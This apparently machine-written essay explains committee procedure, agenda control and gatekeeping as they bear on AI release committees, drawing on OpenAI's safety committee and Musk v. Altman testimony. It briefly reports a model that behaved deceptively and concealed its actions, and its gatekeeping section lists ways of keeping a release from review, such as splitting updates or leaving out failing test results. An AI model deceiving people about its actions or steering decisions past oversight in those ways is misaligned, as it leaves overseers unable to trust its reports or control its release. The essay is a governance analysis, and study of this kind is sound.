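# Ex officio members, abstention and agenda control on AI safety committees

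## Ex officio members, votes and abstentions

An ex officio member of a committee belongs to it because of another office they hold. For example, a treasurer may sit on the finance committee for as long as they remain treasurer. The Latin phrase means "from the office", and it doesn't specify whether the member can vote or what else they may do. Many ex officio members vote like everyone else. Others have no vote, vote only to break a tie, or have a vote and seldom use it. Members who rarely or never vote hardly appear in a tally of votes, but one of them may have drafted the agenda, chosen the papers or picked the week when the question came up. Agenda control is power over which questions a body considers, in what form, in what order and when.

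OpenAI gives the chair of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) a seat of this kind. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, and each has its own board. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board and oversees safety and security in both organisations. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement on which the state dropped its objections to OpenAI's restructuring, the SSC chair is not a director of the company. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information that directors regularly receive, but he has no vote. The agreement also confirms that the SSC can halt the release of a model.

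Kolter has no vote on the company's board, but he leads a committee that can stop the company from releasing its main product. His influence depends less on having a board vote than on what he learns at board meetings, which questions reach the committee, and how early they reach it.

### What the phrase settles

The usual authority on this point in the United States is Robert's Rules of Order, a manual of meeting procedure that many societies and boards adopt. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* states that ex officio members have "exactly the same rights and privileges" as all other members, including the vote. The term therefore does not by itself mean "honorary" or "non-voting". Fresno State's *Appointed Positions*, a question-and-answer page on parliamentary procedure, likewise states that ex officio members vote unless the bylaws expressly make them non-voting.

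This is only a default, though, because the manual's rules give way to applicable law, the organisation's bylaws and any special rules it has adopted. A legislature or a company can create an ex officio seat without a vote, and many do. An outsider cannot tell from the title alone whether a seat carries a vote, and has to read the body's own rules.

Even under the default, ex officio members can differ from their colleagues in one respect: they may not count towards the quorum, the number of members who must be present for a decision to be valid. Robert's Rules of Order excludes two kinds of ex officio member from the count, a president whom the bylaws place on every committee and an outsider to the organisation, such as a state governor with a seat on the board of a private college. If that board has ten members including the governor, and its quorum is a majority, then the quorum is five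 of the nine ordinary members, not six of all ten. Four ordinary members and the governor are not enough. Presumably the rule exists because someone with a seat on every committee will miss most meetings, and their absence should not stop business. The governor may still speak, propose and vote at any meeting they attend.

### The rights a seat can carry

A seat on a committee can carry at least seven rights: to attend, to receive the papers, to speak, to propose a motion, to set the agenda, to vote, and to break a tie. Rules can grant these in almost any combination. Someone who may attend but gets no papers first hears a proposal at the meeting, as its sponsors present it. Someone who gets the papers a week ahead can look for what is missing and call the voting members before they meet.

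Under Robert's Rules of Order, every member has a share in setting the agenda, though people often credit that right to the chair. A president commonly prepares a proposed agenda, but it binds nobody until the assembly adopts it at the start of the meeting, and any member may first move to add an item. Someone who attends without being a member cannot make that motion, so a person who loses membership can lose both a vote and the ordinary means of bringing a question before the body.

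The table places five figures by these rights. It gives the usual position, which a body's own rules may alter.

| Figure | Attend | Receive papers | Speak | Propose | Set the agenda | Vote | Break ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ex officio member | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Has a share | Yes | No special vote |
| Non-voting member | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the rules allow | If the rules allow | No | No |
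| Board observer | Yes | Yes | If the agreement allows | No | No | No | No |
| Presiding officer with a tie-break vote | Yes | Yes | Yes, often with restraint | Seldom | Often drafts it | No | Yes |
| Member who abstains | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Has a share | Yes, but unused | No special vote |

A board observer has a right to attend a company board's meetings and receive its papers, but is not a director and has no vote. Kolter is an observer by virtue of his office as chair of the SSC, but he is not an ex officio member of the company's board because he is not a member of it. The clause in the California Attorney General's agreement lists attendance and information, but not speaking or proposing. He can be expected to speak at meetings, but the clause does not give him a right to. An observer who may speak is in much the same position as a non-voting member. The term "non-voting participant"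 covers both, and means anyone who may attend and speak at a body's meetings but has no vote.

The presiding officer is the person who chairs the meeting. Under Robert's Rules of Order, a chair who is a member may vote in other situations besides a tie, contrary to a widespread belief. On a committee, or on a board with no more than about a dozen members present, such a chair may propose, debate and vote like anyone else. In a larger assembly, the chair normally refrains from doing so to appear impartial, but may still vote in a ballot or whenever the vote would change the result. For example, the chair may vote against a motion that leads by one, which produces a tie and defeats the motion. A casting vote, or tie-break vote in the strict sense, may be used only when the other votes are equal.

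The chair of a small body can be limited to tie-breaking votes only by a specific law or bylaw, not by custom. Fresno State's page discusses a group whose president had by custom voted only to break ties, until a new president objected. According to the page, the custom had no standing as parliamentary law.

The last row of the table is nearly identical to the first. A member who abstains gives up only one vote and may vote on the next motion. Colleagues who want a majority therefore have more reason to bargain with that member than with an observer, who can never vote.

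### Abstention, recusal and absence

A member who abstains is present and entitled to vote, but votes neither for nor against. People abstain because they are undecided, feel poorly informed, or mildly disapprove but do not want a fight, and the tally does not show which. Whether an abstention affects the outcome depends on which total the rule compares the votes with.

Recusal means withdrawing from a matter, usually because of a conflict of interest. It ought to cover the discussion as well as the vote, since a member who argues for an hour and then declines to vote has only abstained. Committee members can also recuse themselves from matters in their other jobs. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined the SSC in September 2026, also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation stated that in his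 work for the center he will recuse himself from all matters relating to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His recusal therefore also covers evaluations of models made by OpenAI's competitors.

Bodies differ in how far they can insist on recusal. Under Robert's Rules of Order, a member with a direct personal or financial interest that the other members do not share should not vote, but nobody can compel that member to abstain. An organisation that wants recusal to be binding has to write its own rule.

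Absence mainly affects the quorum. For example, a committee of seven has a quorum of four, and only four members attend. Two vote for a motion, one votes against and one abstains. If the rule is a majority of votes cast, the motion passes. If the abstaining member had gone home before the vote, the committee would have lost its quorum and could not have validly decided anything. Under Robert's Rules of Order, however, a quorum, once established, is presumed to continue until the chair or another member points out that it has gone.

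A general encyclopedia entry on ex officio membership states that in some groups such members may frequently abstain, but it doesn't name the groups. The entry also describes councils in the Philippines and Hong Kong, and the general remark is not evidence that members of either abstain often. In a Philippine city council, the local heads of the village league and of the youth councils sit ex officio with the same rights as other councillors, while the vice mayor presides and votes only in a tie. When a motion passes by seven votes to four, the vice mayor has not abstained, because the vice mayor had no vote to cast. In Hong Kong's Executive Council, the secretaries who run government bureaux have since 2005 attended only for items that concern their portfolios, a practice that concerns attendance rather than abstention. Members of these bodies may also abstain, but voting records would be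 needed to show how often.

### What a release committee decides

Here, a release committee is any body inside or above an AI developer that approves, delays or refuses the release of a model, whatever its name or other duties. It decides roughly whether this model, with these safeguards, should go to these users now, and its answer need not be a plain yes or no.

Within a month in 2026, OpenAI released one model with restrictions and declined to release its successor. It restricted Astra after finding that it was the first OpenAI model to pose a "critical" cybersecurity risk (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). It held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The successor had behaved more deceptively than Astra and did not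 tell people about actions it had or had not taken, according to Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

Committee members usually work from documents rather than testing a model themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how these documents are prepared. Before a release, staff run automated tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report then lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the risk that remains. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel whose members are appointed for one-year terms by the chief executive or a designee. The panel can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose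 other conditions. The chief executive or designee then makes the final decision, and can do so without the panel.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse management's decisions. Under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company's leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. By then, other people have chosen the tests, written up the results and framed a recommendation. The update also provides for regular contact with the safety and security teams, which gives the committee some information beyond management's account. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, the committee can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

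The framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, objects that the framework still describes the old corporate structure. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would update the framework. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, refers readers to the same decision procedure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. A committee that learns of a model only shortly before public release may therefore first consider it after the company's staff have been using it for some time.

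In testimony at the *Musk v. Altman* trial, which Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter said that the SSC had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said that on many other occasions the committee delayed a model simply by asking for information or more data before its final review. A participant without a vote can also ask for data, but the SSC's requests presumably carried weight because everyone knew that it could stop the release.

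## How whoever sets the agenda can decide the result

When OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee asked for more data, the model stayed unreleased. That was the default outcome, which is what happens if a committee rejects a proposal or decides nothing. Defaults differ between committees. If a committee cannot agree, the model stays unreleased when the company needs the committee's consent, but goes out when the committee can only halt a release.

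A chair who has no vote but controls the agenda can offer the members a single proposal, which they may accept only to avoid the default. The chair can also put several options to a series of votes and choose the order. With either method, the chair can often decide the result even though only the members vote.

### One proposal, take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) sets out the standard model of a vote on a single proposal. Only one person or group, the agenda-setter, can make proposals. Voters must choose between the setter's proposal and the default, even if most of them would prefer another option.

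Suppose five members of a release committee are deciding how much longer to test a model. They want 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 more weeks, and each prefers whichever option is closer to their own figure. The chair wants 1 week, has no vote, and is the only person who can make a proposal.

If rejection means 12 weeks of testing, the chair can propose 1 week and win. The member who wants 6 weeks has the deciding vote. One week is five weeks too short for that member, but 12 weeks is six weeks too long, so they vote yes along with the members who want 2 and 4 weeks. The proposal passes three votes to two.

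If rejection means 8 weeks, a proposal of 1 week fails, because the member who wants 6 weeks is now only two weeks from the default and will reject anything further than that from 6. The best the chair can do is just over 4 weeks. If rejection means 6 weeks, the chair gains nothing, because that member already has exactly what they want and the members who want 8 and 12 oppose anything shorter.

| If the committee says no | Shortest testing the chair can get | Members in favour |
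|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 1 week | Those who want 2, 4 and 6 |
| 10 weeks | Just over 2 weeks | Those who want 2, 4 and 6 |
| 8 weeks | Just over 4 weeks | Those who want 2, 4 and 6 |
| 6 weeks | 6 weeks, the default | No shorter proposal passes |
| 4 weeks | 4 weeks, the default | No shorter proposal passes |

For any default longer than 6 weeks, the chair gets twice the middle member's figure, minus the default, or 1 week if that is longer. The members and their wishes are the same in every row, so the change in the default alone moves the result from 1 week to 6.

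In this example, a long compulsory testing period lets a chair in a hurry get almost no testing, even though it looks like a cautious default. A chair who wanted 12 weeks would prefer a default of immediate release, because the committee would then accept anything up to just under 12 weeks. Whether a default is safe therefore depends partly on who writes the proposals, which makes a safety committee harder to design. In the last row, a majority would like more than 4 weeks, but the chair can prevent it by proposing nothing.

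Romer and Rosenthal wrote about public spending, where the setter is an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget voters will approve. In one example, a highway department proposes to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay for a new one, and if it is bad enough they will approve a bridge so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one. Romer and Rosenthal also warned about "zero-base" budgeting, in which a programme's funding lapses unless legislators renew it. Reformers meant it to control spending, but if legislators could not bear to lose a programme, the threat of zero funding helps the agency get a bigger budget.

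The model relies on strong assumptions: the setter knows what every voter wants, everyone turns up, there is a single vote and nobody makes deals. The middle member is also not always decisive. They are in the committee example because each member dislikes a week too many exactly as much as a week too few. In the bridge example, the voters' preferences have less regular shapes, and each of the three voters is decisive at some level of disrepair.

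The most important assumption for a committee is that only the chair can make proposals. Suppose the default is 12 weeks, the chair proposes 1, and any member may move an amendment. Someone moves to replace 1 week with 6. Four of the five members prefer 6 to 1, and four of the five then prefer 6 to 12. When members can amend freely, the committee reaches the middle member's figure whatever the default, and the chair's advantage disappears. Laboratory results fit this reasoning reasonably well. Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions under Alternative Procedural Rules*, ran committees under ordinary majority rule and under "closed" rules, which restrict what members may propose. In all cases the committees' choices were fairly close to the core, meaning the options that no group with the power to change the decision would want to change. Restricting proposals can change which options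 are in the core.

### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school districts provided a test of the setter model, because their defaults varied for reasons that no current official controlled. The default was the amount of tax a district could levy without asking its voters. As Romer and Rosenthal describe the law, this amount depended on the district's spending in 1916, increased by 6% a year. It was enough to run the schools in some districts, but close to nothing in many others. To levy more, a district needed a majority in a referendum on a proposal written by the school authorities. Under the setter model, districts with the worst defaults should have spent more than otherwise similar ones, whereas the 1916 figure should have made no difference if the result was simply what the middle voter wanted.

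In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) analysed 111 school districts that held budget elections in 1971. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to keep its schools open. After adjusting for income, tax price and students per household, they found that proposals were about 14% higher in districts whose default budget fell just below that threshold than in districts just above it. The average proposal was $957 per student.

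The voters also misjudged the default. Districts received state aid whatever the result of the referendum, on average about $229 per student, but the estimates suggest that voters behaved as if this money did not exist. With the aid counted, nearly every district would have been above the threshold for closure. Much of the setter's power therefore came from voters overestimating the threat of closure. A committee member who believes, rightly or wrongly, that the only alternative to this week's release is a six-month delay is in a similar position.

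The setters did not always win. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed a budget at the first attempt, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and four at the fourth. But setters conceded little after a defeat. Of the 42 districts that had to vote again, 16 resubmitted exactly the same proposal, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut it by more than 2%.

Sometimes the default took effect. In November 1981 voters in Estacada rejected a $2.9 million tax increase by 1,784 votes to 1,635, and the superintendent closed the schools until further notice, according to Education Week's *Oregon County Closes Schools Indefinitely* (1981). The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that in Sandy, after three defeats, the school board trimmed its budget and warned that the schools would close if the levy failed again. It failed by 35 votes, and they closed three days later. These closures made later threats credible,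 but they also show that a setter who misjudges the voters can end up with the outcome both sides wanted to avoid.

In 1987 Oregon voters changed the default by approving a constitutional amendment that let districts go on levying the amount last approved (Ballotpedia, *Oregon Measure 2, Continue School District Property Taxes Amendment (May 1987)*). With this "safety net", a district whose proposal failed could still spend at least what it had spent the year before. *The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that the change sharply limited setters' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets. This is probably the best evidence for the model, because the default changed while the state and its referendum system stayed the same. The superintendent in Gresham, where voters had defeated a levy, complained that the safety net had given communities "a false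 sense of security" (The Christian Science Monitor, *Oregon tackles school-funding reform*). That year 37 of the state's 304 districts were running on the default.

Romer and Rosenthal helped write both of these studies of their own model. A separate study, *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, covered referenda between 1981 and 1986 and similarly concluded that large districts used low defaults and the implied threat of closure to get more spending than voters wanted.

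### The order of the votes

When a committee has three or more options, it usually votes on them in pairs, and the order of the pairs can decide the winner. For example, three members might be choosing between releasing a model, releasing it to a limited group, and delaying its release.

- Ana prefers release, then limited release, then delay.
- Ben prefers limited release, then delay, then release.
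- Chloe prefers delay, then release, then limited release.

Ana and Chloe both prefer release to limited release. Ana and Ben both prefer limited release to delay. Ben and Chloe both prefer delay to release. Each option therefore beats one of the others by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin, which is called a voting cycle. Each member's preferences are consistent, but the group as a whole has no favourite.

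In this example, a non-voting chair who sets the order of the votes can decide the result. The committee votes on two options, then on the winner against the third, and whichever option the chair puts last wins. If release comes last, limited release beats delay in the first vote and then loses to release. If limited release comes last, delay beats release and then loses to limited release. If delay comes last, release beats limited release and then loses to delay.

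The wording of the opening question can also decide the result, even when each possible question sounds reasonable. Suppose each member votes for the side that contains their favourite option. If the chair first asks whether to release the model in any form, Ana and Ben say yes, and the committee then picks full release over limited release. If the chair first asks whether to release the model without restrictions, Ben and Chloe say no, and the committee then picks limited release over delay. If the chair first asks whether to compromise on a limited release, Ana and Chloe say no, and the committee then picks delay over full release.

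A cycle arises only when members disagree in a particular way. If two of the three members share a first choice, it wins whatever the order of votes. Even if they don't, one option may beat each of the others. If Chloe ranked limited release second instead of last, it would beat release with her vote and Ben's, and beat delay with Ana's and Ben's. It would then win wherever the chair placed it on the agenda, as long as the chair included it. The example about weeks of testing has no cycle because the members' preferences lie along a single scale, and the middle figure beats every other.

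### Members who look ahead

So far the members have voted for whichever option they like better in each pair. A member who knows the others' preferences and the rest of the agenda can get a result they prefer by voting differently. Suppose release comes last. Ben can see that if limited release wins the first vote, it will then lose to release, which he likes least. He votes for delay instead, and delay wins.

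| Option put last | Winner if members vote their preferences | Winner if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Delay |
| Limited release | Limited release | Release |
| Delay | Delay | Limited release |

Strategic voting changes every result in the table, but the chair can still get any of the three outcomes. A chair who wants release and expects strategic voters puts limited release last.

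With more options, strategic voting does restrict the chair. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) describes a theorem by the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast. If the chair must announce the whole agenda in advance and members vote strategically, the chair cannot obtain any option that the default "covers". Roughly, the default covers an option if it beats that option and everything that option beats. The paper also describes a restraint in ordinary parliamentary procedure, which normally puts the default last, so any other option must beat it in a straight vote to win. If delay is the default for Ana, Ben and Chloe, the chair can get limited release by offering it alone but cannot get full release, because two members prefer delay to full release.

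That protection depends on the agenda being fixed. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a setter who makes proposals one at a time and chooses each after seeing the last result. Whatever passes becomes the new default until the next vote. The paper proves that, given enough rounds, the setter gets their favourite outcome from any starting point, even though the voters look ahead. The result holds if every other outcome has an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer to it.

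Ana, Ben and Chloe meet this condition if the chair wants release first, limited release second and delay last. Suppose the default is delay and there is time for two votes. The chair first proposes limited release. If it passes, the chair next proposes full release, which beats limited release. If it fails, delay is still the default, and the chair proposes limited release again, which beats delay. The first vote is therefore a choice between release and limited release as the final result. Chloe votes for limited release, the option she likes least, because it leads to release, which she likes better. Ana votes the same way. The committee releases the model, although Ben and Chloe, a majority, both preferred delay and could foresee the result.

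A third vote between release and delay would undo this, so the chair needs the voting to stop. Ali and colleagues compare their result with earlier work on negotiations that can continue forever, where the agenda setter's power is severely limited because decisions can always be reconsidered. A setter therefore gains from a deadline and has a reason to invent one. A launch date would work if nobody could reopen the question afterwards. Ali and colleagues also found that a setter can benefit from combining a simple decision with other matters, because the condition is easier to satisfy when members can disagree about more issues.

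### McKelvey's theorem

The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed how far a chair could, in principle, shift a committee's decision when members disagree about more than one thing. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe must now decide both how many weeks to test a model and how many thousand people may use it at first. Ana wants 10 weeks and 10,000 users, Ben wants 18 weeks and 10,000 users, and Chloe wants 10 weeks and 18,000 users. One week matters as much to them as one thousand users, so each member's dissatisfaction is the straight-line distance between a proposal and what they want. The committee starts from a fair compromise of 12 weeks and 12,000 users, and the chair proposes four changes in turn.

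| Plan | Ana's distance | Ben's distance | Chloe's distance | In favour of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks, 12,000 users | 2.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 | Starting point |
| 15 weeks, 15,000 users | 7.1 | 5.8 | 5.8 | Ben, Chloe |
| 15 weeks, 6,000 users | 6.4 | 5.0 | 13.0 | Ana, Ben |
| 21 weeks, 12,000 users | 11.2 | 3.6 | 12.5 | Ben, Chloe |
| No testing, 12,000 users | 10.2 | 18.1 | 11.7 | Ana, Chloe |

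Every change passes by two votes to one. After four votes the committee has abolished testing, although all three members wanted at least ten weeks of it and preferred the original plan to this outcome.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, assumed that options vary along two or more dimensions and that each voter prefers whichever of two options is nearer to their ideal. He proved that a chain of majority votes then leads from any option to any other, unless some option is unbeaten, which almost never happens. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, relaxed the assumption about distance, requiring only that preferences be continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The chain can reach almost any option, including one that every voter likes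 less than the starting point.

A chair can use such a chain only if the chair knows everyone's preferences, members vote for whichever option they prefer at each step, and there is no limit on how many proposals the chair makes or how different they are. Members must also act on tiny improvements. Chloe supports the plan for 21 weeks because it reduces her distance from 13.0 to 12.5, but a real committee member might well not support a plan for so small a gain.

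Feld and colleagues argue that these conditions keep real committees much closer to the centre than the theorem suggests. They measure the room for manipulation with a circle called the yolk, which is the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the members' ideal points on either side. If the members' ideal points are spread evenly around a central point, the yolk is small, and a chair needs a long series of proposals that swing back and forth to move the committee away from the centre. Moving it towards the centre is much easier. The committee in the example swings somewhat like this, going from 15 weeks to 21 and then to none. If any member could propose returning to the original plan, that proposal would win unanimously.

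### Agendas in real committees and in the laboratory

The best-known experiments on agendas began when a large flying club was about to choose a new fleet of aircraft. Its members included Charles Plott and Michael Levine, who taught at the California Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California. According to *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978), earlier discussions had cut the options from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, opinions were strong, and the club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They applied a theory of how groups respond when an agenda sorts the options into groupings and voters eliminate them in stages.

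One meeting proves little, since the club might have made the same choice anyway. Plott and Levine therefore ran laboratory committees that eliminated options in a sequence of votes, with conversation between members tightly restricted. They concluded that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental" and that control of the agenda alone can sometimes control a group's decision, but wrote that nobody yet knew the limits of the range in which this held.

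The restriction on talking was a weakness, because people who can talk might notice the trick or agree on a compromise. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) addressed this in *Communication and Agenda Influence* with an experiment that encouraged discussion. The agenda remained a predominant factor in what the groups chose, although several theories and some earlier results had suggested that it would matter less.

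### A right to change the agenda

Members can also amend the chair's draft agenda if the rules allow it, as Robert's Rules of Order do. This is a strong defence when the chair has left out an option that would beat all the others, because a majority then has a clear reason to put it back.

Letting members change the order works less well when their majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose the chair puts release last and the members vote their preferences, so release will win. Ben and Chloe both prefer delay to release, and together they can move delay to the end. But Ana and Ben prefer limited release to delay, so they have just as good a reason to change the order again. The disagreement about the options becomes a disagreement about the agenda, and the result depends on when the chair or the rules stop the procedural motions.

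Members may also punish a chair they think is manipulating them. Fischbacher and Schudy (2010), in *Agenda Setting and Reciprocal Vote Trading*, studied laboratory committees that voted on a series of separate bills, with a chair who could influence the order. Members who return favours can trade votes without a binding agreement, which gives the chair new ways to manipulate the sequence, but the same members may turn against a chair who does so. A chair with no vote has none to trade and relies on members' votes to get anything passed, so a reputation for rigging agendas could make that much harder.

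## How a decision is kept from a committee

Gatekeeping is the part of agenda control that keeps a question from reaching the body that would decide it. A chair who puts a bad proposal to a committee can lose the vote, but gatekeeping avoids that risk because it requires no vote. The minutes seldom record it.

### Power over what is never decided

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticized their colleagues' usual way of measuring power, which was to pick some important decisions and record who got their way. Robert Dahl had recently studied New Haven, Connecticut, this way. Bachrach and Baratz objected that the method misses people who use their power to confine debate to questions that cannot hurt them.

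"Two Faces of Power" gives the example of a professor who dislikes a long-standing policy and resolves to attack it at the next faculty meeting, but then says nothing. He may fear that colleagues will think him disloyal, expect to be alone, or assume that the institution would shelve whatever he proposed. A researcher who read the minutes would find no dispute and might conclude that everybody liked the policy.

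Suppressed decisions are hard to identify, because a researcher cannot easily observe something that did not happen, and almost any topic a committee never discussed could count as suppressed. Bachrach and Baratz proposed starting with an institution's established values and procedures, asking who benefits from them, and only then looking at its decisions. This method still requires a lot of judgement. The evidence is firmer when a rule required somebody to submit a question to the committee and they did not. AI developers often have such rules for new models.

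In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins measured blocking power in the US House of Representatives by counting how often a party is "rolled", meaning that most of its members vote against a bill and it passes anyway. Suppose the majority party has 235 members and the minority 200. A bill supported by 90 members of the majority party and 150 of the minority passes by 240 votes to 195, although 145 members of the majority party oppose it. If the majority party's leaders control which bills reach the floor, they can prevent this by never scheduling the bill. Cox and McCubbins found that the majority party was rolled on only a few per cent of votes on the final passage of bills, and the minority party far more often.

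A majority party's low rate of losses on the floor does not prove that anyone blocked a bill. A bill needs the support of the members in the middle, who usually belong to the majority party, so that party would lose fairly seldom even if every bill reached the floor. Similarly, if a release committee never approves anything that the chief executive opposes, the chief executive may be controlling what it sees, or the two may simply agree.

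### Four ways to keep a question away

The simplest way to keep a decision from a committee is to rule that it needs no review. Whoever applies the rule can do this, whether a lawyer, a committee secretary or an executive who reports what the lawyers think. Suppose a company makes 40 releases in a year and its lawyers exempt 30 of them. If the committee rejects two of the other ten, it looks strict, but it has seen only a quarter of the releases. A committee can guard against this by deciding for itself what falls within its remit and requiring written notice of every exemption. In the US House of Representatives, 218 members can sign a petition to bring a bill to the floor when a committee will not release it.

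Delay can change a committee's decision when the company can go ahead in the meantime. Suppose five members must decide whether to halt a release. They estimate the harm a halt would prevent at $2 million, $4 million, $6 million, $8 million and $12 million respectively, and each votes for a halt if their estimate exceeds its cost. Before the company has announced anything, a halt costs $3 million and four members vote for it. Once customers have signed contracts, it costs $7 million and only two do, although the members have learned nothing new about the model. Whoever finished the papers late, or booked the meeting for the week after the contracts were signed, changed the result. If the company needs the committee's consent before it can act, delay mostly hurts the company, although members will still feel some pressure from a launch date that customers already know.

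A large change can also escape review if it is split into several small ones. Suppose a rule requires review of any update that raises a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities by at least 10 points. Four updates of 6 points each would raise the score by 24 points without any review. The engineers and product managers who decide what counts as one update may not intend this. Measuring each change from the last version the committee reviewed would fix the problem, because the second update would bring the total increase to 12 points and trigger a review. Trials need similar treatment, because a company can call a release to one country a trial.

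Finally, a question can reach the committee without the facts that would give members reason to debate it. Suppose the committee will accept an average failure rate of up to 2%, and a model fails 1%, 1%, 1%, 5% and 7% of the time on five tests. The average is 3%, but a paper that describes only the first three tests can correctly report an average of 1% for them. Whoever writes the paper can leave out the other tests, as can the executive who presents it. Members can ask for the missing tests only if they suspect there are any. It helps if they can see the full results and question the people who ran the tests. ETV Bharat reported that OpenAI announced a partial safeguard in December 2023. Its new Safety Advisory Group would send the safety reports it reviewed to the company's leadership and board at the same time. This would stop leadership from withholding a report from the board, but someone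 would still choose what went into it.

### Three incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI made that change a month after its directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned. Much of what is known about the previous year comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of betraying its charitable purpose. A federal court in Oakland, California, heard the case in spring 2026.

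This evidence mainly concerns the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, its main investor. Futurum Group's *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* quotes Microsoft's description of the board from October 2023. The two companies had set capability thresholds above which a model needed review before its first release or "downstream deployment". The Deployment Safety Board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which had not yet formed its own Safety and Security Committee. That committee was announced in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2025).

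Press reports and lawyers have sometimes run together three matters that concerned different models or versions.

| Matter | Review by the Deployment Safety Board | What Altman reportedly said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Three enhancements to GPT-4, winter 2022 | It had approved one of the three | He told the directors that it had approved all three |
| Test of GPT-4 in India through Microsoft's search engine, Bing | None before the test | He did not tell the directors |
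| GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, 2023 | Mira Murati testified that she made sure it took place | He told Murati that the lawyers did not require it |

### The ruling that no review was needed

Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether, as she understood it, he was telling the truth, she answered "No". According to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. She testified that the two men's accounts did not match, so as a precaution she made sure the Deployment Safety Board reviewed the model.

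If her account is right, Altman tried to settle the question with a ruling, which required neither an argument that the model was safe nor a vote on the Deployment Safety Board. The attempt failed because Murati could ask the lawyer directly and was senior enough to send the model for review anyway. An engineer who heard the same thing from the chief executive might well have accepted it.

The evidence for what Altman said comes mostly from Murati. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, included the incident in the complaints he collected about Altman, but he relied largely on screenshots from her. A book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, provides some further support. *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises an excerpt in which Kwon, OpenAI's head lawyer, said he had not given the advice that Altman attributed to him. Altman may have misunderstood Kwon, but a mistaken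 report of legal advice would have kept the model from the Deployment Safety Board just as a lie would.

Peters's report does not name the model, but thezvi's summary identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave a different account of the same model, according to Piedmont Exedra. He contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Molo asked David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true, and Schizer gave the opinion that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Murati's sworn account is better evidence, and it contradicts Molo's first claim, since she said that the review took place.

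### The release in India

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on safety, testified that Microsoft deployed an early version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She did not think the model was very risky, but *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports her concern that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

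In this case Microsoft, one of the two companies that ran the Deployment Safety Board, went ahead with the test without the board. A later review could recommend changes but could no longer decide whether the test should happen. thezvi argues that some of the effects may be permanent, because the test's results ended up in the data that developers use to train later models. How far Altman was responsible is less clear. thezvi writes that Altman allowed the test, whereas Campbell's testimony was about what Microsoft did. Microsoft's description of the review thresholds dates from October 2023, after the test, so it does not settle whether anyone broke a rule.

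Windows Central, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that an independent director learned of the missing review from an employee rather than from Altman, after a board meeting that Altman had attended. The directors could not have stopped the test by then, but they could have asked why the safety process had failed and whether it would fail again.

### What the directors knew

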